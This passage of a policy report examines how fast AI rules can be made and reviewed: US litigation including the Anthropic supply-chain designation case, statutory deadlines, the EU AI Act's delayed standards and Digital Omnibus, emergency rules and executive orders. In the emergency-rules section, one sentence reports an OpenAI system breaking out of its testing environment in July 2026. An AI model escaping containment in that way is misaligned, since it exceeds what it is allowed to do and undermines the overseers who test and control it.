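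Writing a rule quickly may make it more likely to lose in court, but the evidence is too weak to show that it does. Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, studied economically significant rules proposed over four years and recorded the jobs of the officials listed as contacts for each. Agencies finished a rule sooner when more kinds of staff worked closely on it, but the faster rules appeared more likely to lose when challenged. A study of 126 rules by Carrigan and two other co-authors found no clear sign of this.

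Studies like these also have a selection problem, because opponents choose which rules to challenge. Suppose an agency issues 100 fast rules and 100 slow ones, and 20 in each group contain a mistake serious enough that the agency would lose in court. Companies sue over all the slow rules but only 40 of the fast ones, including the 20 with mistakes. The agency then loses half of the cases over fast rules and a fifth of the cases over slow ones, although both groups are equally sound. A different pattern of lawsuits could make fast rules look better than they are.

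Agencies adapt to the risk of losing in court. Revesz examined how they did this in the last two years of the Biden administration, when he headed OIRA and so was involved in some of what he describes. Agencies published priority rules earlier in the election year, which made it harder for the next Congress to cancel them. They wrote more clauses asking courts to keep the rest of a rule if one part was struck down, and explained at greater length how the remaining parts would work without it. They also described older regulations that resembled the new one, to show that the power they were using was not "unheralded".

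An AI office could easily copy the first two measures. A well-drafted rule would keep the duty to report incidents in force even if a court struck down compulsory audits. The third measure would be harder to copy because a new office has few older rules to cite.

These precautions matter more now that lawsuits have become more political. State attorneys general routinely sue administrations of the other party. Revesz notes that Republican attorneys general often filed in districts where a single judge, known to be hostile to regulation, would hear the case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who are not part of a lawsuit, but it left open whether judges may still cancel a rule nationwide.

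### Suing over a rule that does not exist

A developer that dislikes a new rule can challenge the final text in court, but someone who wants a rule has no text to challenge. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to act only if the law requires that specific action. No federal statute now requires an agency to regulate frontier developers, so a court cannot order an agency to do so.

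People can petition an agency for a rule and sue if it refuses or does not answer, but this is slow. Environmental groups asked the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, the Supreme Court rejected its reasons in 2007, and the first national standards followed in 2010. A change of president probably did as much as the ruling to produce them.

Standing rules widen this difference. Courts usually require a concrete and imminent injury. A developer can show a judge what it will have to spend on compliance, but a person who fears an AI catastrophe shares a small, uncertain and much disputed risk with everyone else. The law therefore protects companies from bad AI rules much better than it protects the public when a needed rule is missing.

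### Deadlines

Congress can reduce this imbalance by giving the agency a date. A missed deadline is a plain breach of a legal duty, so someone with standing can ask a court to enforce it. Wu, in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025), collected evidence on how well this works:

- About 8 percent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, according to a 2008 study by Gersen and O'Connell.
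- Where agencies had a date for completing an action, they finished an average of 386 days late, or 508 days late for significant actions.
- The EPA missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required, or 76 percent, according to GAO.
- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, called for more than 400 rules. By May 2023 agencies had written 224 of them, and not all of those were final.

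These figures show that a deadline does not reliably predict when a rule will be finished. Deadlines may still help, because the same rules might have taken longer without them. Congress can take credit for setting an ambitious date and let the agency take the blame for missing it.

A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit over delay usually gets a new deadline, which the agency may then meet with a poor rule. In 2009 the EPA agreed to reconsider its outdated standard for lead in household dust, which harms children's brains. Eight years later it had issued nothing, and a federal appeals court ordered it to act. The agency tightened the standard in 2019, but in 2021 the same court held that the new standard was also unlawful because the agency had considered factors other than health. The EPA issued a stricter rule in 2024.

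Deadlines can also harm rules without deadlines, because an understaffed agency will move people to whatever a judge has ordered. The evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of rules is mixed. Carrigan and Mills give some reason to worry about haste, but in Carrigan's other study, rules with a deadline did somewhat better in court than rules without one.

Wu proposes a reward instead of a penalty. If an agency finished on time, courts would review its rule less strictly, or not at all. The agency would then have less reason to spend months preparing for every possible objection. Wu accepts that agencies might make worse decisions without full review, and that the idea does not suit an agency whose aims conflict with those of Congress.

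That condition is a serious obstacle for AI, because an administration opposed to regulation could issue an empty rule a day before the deadline and nobody could challenge it. It would be safer for courts to reward punctuality only by forgiving gaps in a rule's explanation, while still checking whether the rule does what the statute requires.

The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would need someone who could sue the agency for missing it. A company waiting for a licence to audit developers would probably have standing. A state might too, if its own law had been displaced by a federal duty that nobody was enforcing yet. Congress could also require the agency to publish a draft by an earlier date, so that a delay would be visible before the final deadline.

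### The Anthropic designation

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows how courts handle a government decision made in days. In late 2025 the department asked for the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply.

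It refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department completed the designation on March 3 under two statutes. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets a company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. Challenges under the other statute start in a district court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

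Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures within weeks. On August 27, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand and exceeded the statute. She also applied the *State Farm* test. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The statute required him to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had.

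The memorandum also wrongly warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to evidence the government did not dispute, the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. Lin wrote that Anthropic could readily have corrected this misunderstanding if anyone had told it about the concern. A few days' notice would have been enough to fix the error before the government acted, and she found no emergency that justified acting without notice.

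The D.C. Circuit treated the government far more favourably. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation during the case, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed the department's needs during an active military conflict against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reported that the department reconsidered and confirmed its decision on June 3. Anthropic challenged that decision too.

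On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
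|---|---|---|
| Key words of the statute | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Part of the disagreement comes from the different wording of the two laws, and most of the rest is about how far judges should trust the government on national security. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the majority's view that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deception by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor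 becomes a risk merely by being able and willing to enforce contract terms the department considers unreasonable.

Thayer (2026) defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a response from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the president's agenda. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which both sides agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to bar other contractors from using Anthropic's products in their military work.

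On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government completed the designation in four days, but the courts took more than six months to rule on it and reached opposite conclusions. That is quick for litigation, but the D.C. Circuit left the part it was reviewing in force throughout, and Anthropic says the government's actions cost it billions of dollars. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, developers that sell to the military will have a reason to drop safety restrictions that officials dislike. The court's deference to the government could also help a government that needed to act quickly against a dangerous model.

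### Constitutional challenges to state AI laws

State AI laws face different lawsuits than federal regulations do, because the federal Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to states. Opponents can argue that a state law burdens commerce between states, though the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law makes that argument difficult to win. The First Amendment is probably the greater danger to disclosure laws, because it limits the government's power to force people to speak.

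In two 2024 cases, *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for California blocked parts of state laws that made internet companies write reports. One law required social media companies to explain how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The other required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought both laws probably forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. Judges are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells.

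A duty to report that someone stole a model's weights seems safe under these decisions. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, because a developer could call it a forced opinion about a disputed danger. The state could reply that the law only requires the company to describe its own tests and precautions. Legislators can strengthen that reply by requiring specific facts, such as which tests a developer ran and what the results were. This would also make it harder for developers to comply by publishing vague statements like those in xAI's framework.

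Courts can move fast when speech is at stake. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-generated election material about two weeks after Governor Newsom signed it. But no court had ruled in the challenge to Colorado's first AI act by the time legislators replaced the act.

### Review before or after a rule takes effect

Before 1967, companies often could not challenge a rule in court until the government enforced it against them. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before it was enforced, and early challenges have since become normal. They spare companies the choice between obeying a rule that may be unlawful and risking a penalty by breaking it. But judges then have to assess the agency's predictions before anyone has seen how the rule works. If they suspend the rule while they decide,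 the public goes without its protection.

A court that reviews a rule after it takes effect can use evidence from practice, such as a year of incident reports. Later review suits duties that do little lasting harm if they turn out to be unlawful, such as reporting to an agency. But a court should rule before a developer has to publish a trade secret or destroy a model, because neither can be undone. An order to postpone a model's release for a few weeks can be reviewed later.

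Congress could write this distinction into an AI statute. It could require challengers to file in one appeals court within 60 days, keep reporting duties in force during the case, and tell judges to return a badly explained rule to the agency without cancelling it. Emergency rules would need separate treatment, because courts accept an agency's reasons for skipping public comment only in narrow circumstances.

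The D.C. Circuit took about six and a half months to decide Anthropic's petition on an expedited schedule. If an AI reporting rule had to wait that long to take effect, review would more than double the four months a well-staffed agency might need to go from proposal to final text. If the rule applied during review and the developers won, they would have filed two or three quarterly reports that the law did not require.

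## Technical standards and start dates in the European AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but companies that sell AI systems for hiring or exam scoring will not have to meet its main requirements until December 2027. Legislators wrote those requirements in general terms and relied on private standards bodies to work out the technical details. The standards were late, so legislators postponed the requirements in 2026.

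The act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and document their work before they sell the systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Each part has its own start date. The table draws on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service keeps up to date, and on the text of the 2026 amendment.

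| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text, including a chapter on general-purpose models |
| July 2024 | Publication; entry into force on August 1 |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| July 2026 | Amendment enters into force |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply; fines for developers of general-purpose models become possible |
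| December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply |

### How a standard gains legal force

The act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure, because no single figure would suit both a surgical robot and a program that sorts CVs. EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", and standards bodies describe in detail how to meet them. The European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

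1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations.
2. Experts appointed by the national organisations write drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21.
3. The national organisations put each draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
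4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a *harmonised standard*.

A company that follows a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies don't have to use the standard, but one that uses another method must prove that the method meets those requirements.

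The committee works by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity, but an important group can hold up a draft if it keeps objecting to a substantial point. The advantage is that engineers from competing companies have to agree that a test works before it gains legal force. The Commission's checklist covers whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. A vague test would cause the same trouble as the poorly specified crash-test dummy that sank an early American airbag rule.

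The Commission also considered accepting an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which would have saved time. But it found that the standard differed from the act in its idea of risk and in its overall purpose. If the Commission had accepted it, companies could have satisfied the law with procedures designed for a different purpose.

### Why the standards came late

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the act's final text, and asked for the standards by April 2025. That would have given companies about sixteen months to apply them before the high-risk rules began. The committee missed the deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission set a new one. Parliament's researchers give the new deadline as August 2025, but the committee gives it as August 2026. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

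The committee explained the delay in slides for national officials, published as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said the standards were complex and the first of their kind, and that reaching consensus among so many interests took time. Many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard, which makes it harder to combine wide participation with speed. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

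CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures from October of that year. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft's enquiry went well, the national organisations would skip the formal vote, and the committee would leave any comments for the next version.

Skipping a second vote on a text that nearly everyone has accepted seems harmless, but leaving comments for the next version is riskier, because the standard may be published with a real flaw that someone has already pointed out. Companies that followed the flawed text would still have the presumption of conformity until the next version appeared.

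The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it gained legal force on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission had made its request nearly three and a half years earlier. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it mainly concerns how a company organises its work. Standards on more technical subjects, such as cybersecurity and bias, were still in development in October.

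### Who can afford to take part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies are steering the committee towards permissive standards. Euronews (2025) reported that the group counted 143 committee members, of whom 55 percent represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society.

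The Commission answered with a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts use different categories, so they may conflict less than they appear to. Outsiders cannot check either count, because the committee's online platform shows which national organisation appointed each expert but not who employs them. This secrecy is harder to defend than the number of industry experts, and publishing employers' names would not slow the drafting.

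The Commission also argued that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to let engineers design a cybersecurity test, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much more often a hiring program may wrongly reject women than men. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw similarly said in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the process worked well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety, but had serious shortcomings in protecting fundamental rights.

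The EU tries to correct the imbalance by giving about €4.2 million a year in total to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in all standards work, including AI. They have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group for the quality management standard, and the consumer organisation has experts in every group.

Even so, these organisations name the length of the process and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had already reported that experts saw the time commitment as a barrier to civil society. Each extra year of meetings favours participants whose employers pay them to attend, so a longer process is not necessarily fairer.

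### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act, which led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but were still arguing about the act's list of regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on June 29. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

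The amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. It also gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to start marking AI-generated content.

The Omnibus did not postpone the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models, so it changed little for frontier developers. It made the act stricter in some respects. It added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

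Legislators justified the postponement in the regulation's preamble by citing the missing standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, gives the aim as preventing legal uncertainty. The justification has some merit, because some manufacturers may skip an outside assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards. Without standards, they would have had to hire assessors while countries were still setting up the system for approving assessors.

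The requirements never legally depended on the standards. The EU could have let the requirements apply on time and delayed the fines by a year, as it did for general-purpose models. Companies would have been less certain how to comply, but they would have had to start managing the risks. Postponement also penalises companies that prepared on time, and unprepared companies may learn that a late standard can delay a legal deadline.

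The new dates will also exempt some products for much longer than sixteen months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Most AI products change often, so many exemptions will probably be short, but the provision gives companies a reason not to improve an old system.

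*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Omnibus from the other side. It argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that legislators postponed the requirements without fixing them. If so, companies will face the same excessive requirements in December 2027; otherwise, the delay will have left people without useful protection for sixteen months. Either way, the postponement is hard to defend unless the EU uses the time to finish the standards and staff the authorities.

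Parliament and the Council improved on the Commission's plan in one respect, by setting fixed start dates for the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed to start the rules a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Under that plan, companies on the standards committee could have delayed the rules several months by working slowly.

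The delay also supports a finding in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 29 European AI experts in mid-2024, few of them from industry. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts depends more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical details. The high-risk rules stalled because standards and authorities were missing, although legislators had agreed on the requirements two years earlier.

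### Faster instruments for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers use a code of practice instead. The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants, and independent experts led the writing. They published the final code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the act's deadline but three weeks before developers' duties began. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should assess dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons.

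Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, though both still have to obey the act. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, but it does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes formally through an implementing act, which was one way of making the code apply to companies that refuse to sign. The stated reason was that the codes have limited legal effect.

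The Commission can also publish guidelines on how it interprets the law. The guidelines on which models the general-purpose chapter covers took about three months from the start of consultation in April 2025. Guidelines are not always quick, though, and legislators listed late guidance among the reasons for the Omnibus. Courts may also disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

Delegated acts are fully binding and faster than a new law. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. Including the usual four weeks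 for public comment, a change could take as little as four months once the Commission has a draft, or about seven with the extension.

| Instrument | Time | Legal force | Main check it skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (EN 18286) | 3 years 5 months from request | Voluntary, with presumption of conformity | Votes in Parliament and Council |
| Code of practice | Just over 9 months of drafting | Voluntary, no presumption | The same votes, and consensus among national standards organisations |
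| Guidelines on general-purpose models | About 3 months from consultation | The Commission's reading of the law | The same votes |
| Delegated act on the threshold | About 4 to 7 months from draft | Binding | Approval by vote; Parliament or Council can still block it |

*The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg's essay for Verfassungsblog, defends delegated acts as a way for law to keep up with technology. Emborg acknowledged that they sacrifice some democratic legitimacy, because neither Parliament nor the Council has to approve a change, but she thought both kept enough control through their rights to object and to withdraw the Commission's power. Legislators were more cautious than she had hoped. Parliament had wanted to let the Commission add new areas to the high-risk list, but the final act only allows new uses within the existing areas. The Commission can therefore adjust a number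 quickly, but it needs a new law to regulate a danger in an area the act does not list.

The quicker procedures do not remove industry influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* claims that the drafting of the code sidelined civil society. The group had made a similar complaint about the standards committee. The code was at least published before the duties it explains took effect.

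### Whether the general-purpose chapter came too late

France proposed duties for general-purpose AI systems in May 2022, while it chaired the Council's meetings. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it was not the only reason legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter took effect in August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules, which had been in the proposal from the start. It could start earlier because it relied on a code of practice instead of waiting for technical standards.

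The addition was also hurried and incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 severely weakened the binding duties and left important safeguards to the voluntary code. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine any model developer until August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. By then the leading models had gone from answering questions to working as agents.

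Lawmakers did catch the omission during the long procedure, but too late to protect anyone during those years. They could probably have caught it another way. Parliament and the Council added the ban on sexual images while negotiating the Omnibus, because the Commission's proposal did not contain it, and the whole amendment still became law in eight months. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the amendment went through the ordinary procedure, with opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory committees.

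The EU might therefore have passed a narrower act in 2022 and added general-purpose models by amendment. The Commission would have had to propose the amendment, and a full chapter on these models would have been harder to agree on than a ban that hardly anyone opposes. But an earlier act could have created the AI Office sooner, giving its staff more time to learn about the models before supervising them.

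## Emergency rules, executive orders and stop orders

Even the European Commission's quickest instruments take about three months, but American officials can sometimes act within days or hours. An agency can put an urgent rule into force before the public has commented on it, a president can sign an executive order without asking Congress, and some laws let officials order a single company to stop an activity. These methods are faster because they postpone or skip the usual checks.

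### The good cause exception

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and publishes that finding with brief reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an agency may also skip other steps this way, including the small-business analysis. In an emergency, Executive Order 12866 requires White House review only as far as is practicable. An agency with a draft ready could therefore issue a binding rule in a few days.

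Courts read the exception narrowly. They accept that comments are "unnecessary" only when a rule is trivial or the agency has no choice about its content. Most disputes concern emergencies, where judges want evidence of a specific harm that delay would cause. A federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) skip comments on safety rules for Hawaiian air tours after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months. Several judges have rejected claims of urgency from agencies that had themselves waited six to eight months, although the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for a COVID rule covering health workers.

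An AI agency would have its strongest case for using the emergency exception just after an incident. When an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment in July 2026, an agency with the necessary powers could have cited a documented event and required developers to report similar ones. It would be harder to use the exception for a danger that has only been forecast, because courts have refused to accept speculation that the agency's own record does not support, so the exception is better suited to preventing a second accident than a first. It also excuses an agency only from procedure, so an agency that lacks the power to regulate AI developers would still lack it in an emergency.

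Courts sometimes let an agency skip advance notice of a rule when the notice would prompt people to rush to do what the rule would restrict. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, they let the government impose price controls without warning, because sellers who knew a freeze was coming would have raised their prices first. They rejected a similar argument about gas pipelines, partly because nobody can rush a construction project in a few weeks. The argument could matter for AI because a developer can publish a model's weights quickly, much as a seller can change a price. If an agency proposed to restrict publication and then took comments for 60 days, a developer could upload the weights during that time.

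### How often agencies skip steps

*Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (Raso) tested whether agencies skip procedures more often when they are unlikely to be sued for it. It compared three requirements across the same set of federal rules, issued from 1995 to 2012.

| Requirement | Threat of a lawsuit | Share of rules for which agencies avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Moderate | 52% |
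| Analysis of effects on small businesses | Low | Over 92% |
| Analysis of costs imposed on companies and on state, local and tribal governments | Very low | Over 99% |

The pattern fits Raso's theory, but the threat of a lawsuit probably explains only part of it. An agency that skips the public proposal is automatically free of the other two requirements, so the 52 percent in the first row makes up more than half of each figure below it. Still, if the percentages cover the same rules, agencies also skipped the small-business analysis for about five in six of the rules that did go through notice and comment. Many of these rules may hardly have affected small businesses. Raso counted every use of an exemption, whether or not it was lawful.

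By his figures, most rules avoid the small-business analysis, so it cannot slow most of them down, even though officials had named it to GAO as one of their main burdens. But GAO had asked about major and significant rules, where skipping a step is riskier. A binding rule on frontier developers would belong in that group, because the companies can easily afford to sue.

### Interim rules that become permanent

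An agency that uses the good cause exception often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. The agency is then supposed to answer the comments and publish a final version. This seems a sensible compromise for AI, since the rule protects people while the agency considers comments, and the comments can draw on experience with the rule.

The second half often never happens. GAO found that agencies had not responded to comments on about a third of the major interim rules they issued between 2003 and 2010. According to a 2020 American Action Forum count cited by the Congressional Research Service, agencies had not replaced 69 percent of the interim rules from the Obama administration and 82 percent of those from Trump's first term. The second figure is probably too high, because agencies had had little time to finish the newest rules. Some interim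 rules may also have drawn no comments worth answering. Still, an agency has little reason to revisit a rule already in force, particularly when its staff are busy with the next one.

Court rulings give agencies a weak incentive to follow an interim rule with a final one. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court suggested that an agency can satisfy the law by taking comments on an interim rule and then issuing a final rule. An agency that does this is much less likely to lose in court for having skipped comments at the start. Congress could add a stronger incentive by making any interim AI rule expire after a year unless the agency has answered the comments.

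### Using the exception to undo rules

Agencies normally have to go through notice and comment to repeal a regulation too, but on April 9, 2025, President Trump told them to use the good cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) found that few agencies had relied on this argument, perhaps because it is legally weak. A court had already held that an agency cannot skip notice and comment just by declaring its own regulation defective. The Energy Department repealed a rule on water flow in shower heads within a week of a presidential order, but nearly all shower heads already met the standard and nobody sued.

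Agencies had more success postponing rules. In July 2025 the EPA issued interim rules that extended companies' deadlines for controlling pollution from oil and gas sites and from steel plants. Environmental groups argued there was no emergency. The EPA took comments and issued final versions in December, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed both challenges to the interim rules as moot. In the steel case the court wrote that even if the agency had lacked good cause, "we could provide no meaningful relief". The companies gained five months, and the court never decided whether the EPA was entitled to give them that time.

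The administration did not win every case. In 2026 a district court struck down most of an interim rule that restricted immigration appeals. Agencies also did not skip notice and comment unusually often. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that found 31 percent of final rules skipped it in the first half-year of the term. That is below Raso's figure for earlier administrations, although the two counts may use different definitions.

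The good-cause exception helps people who want to postpone a safety rule more than people who want to impose one. A developer facing a new emergency duty can ask a judge to suspend it within days, and has a good chance of succeeding if the agency's evidence is weak. When an agency postpones a duty, the public loses protection immediately, and a later ruling cannot restore the protection lost during the delay. Congress could reduce this difference by requiring courts to decide within a month whether an agency had good cause to delay an AI safety requirement.

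### The chip export rule

The Biden administration issued its most ambitious AI restriction as an interim final rule, five days before it left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 15, 2025, required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It largely exempted 18 close allies and limited how much computing power most other countries could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Commerce Department did not have to show good cause for skipping notice and comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that process. The Act also exempts them from ordinary court review.

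Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, and the public had until then to comment on it. In May President Trump announced that he would rescind it, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. On May 13, two days before the deadline, the department said it would repeal the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The department had not answered the comments or issued a final version of the rule.

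The department did not send a replacement for White House review until February 2026. It had disabled the old rule with an announcement, but took at least nine months to write a new one. The original might have lasted longer if the Biden administration had proposed it a year earlier and won over the chip makers and allied governments that objected to it. It might also have failed sooner. The exemption from procedure allowed one administration to issue the rule and the next to abandon it without hearing from the public.

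### Two executive orders on frontier AI

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but cannot create new duties for private companies unless a statute allows it. President Biden's 2023 order consisted mostly of instructions to agencies, apart from the reporting duty for frontier developers.

Some of the work survived after President Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute days after Biden signed the order, and its staff had built working relationships with developers. The new administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute was useful to both administrations, and closing it would have meant giving up early access to companies' models.

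Trump signed his own order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the signed version as scaled back. An executive order avoids the veto points in Congress, but a single adviser can still block it, and outsiders may never see what changed.

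The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

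Sixty days is very fast for a government testing programme. But a developer can refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that 30 days may not be long enough to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. By mid-October, more than two months after the deadline, the administration had not published its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered. A notice-and-comment rule would have taken longer, but the agency would have had to publish its terms.

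### The Cyber Safety Review Board

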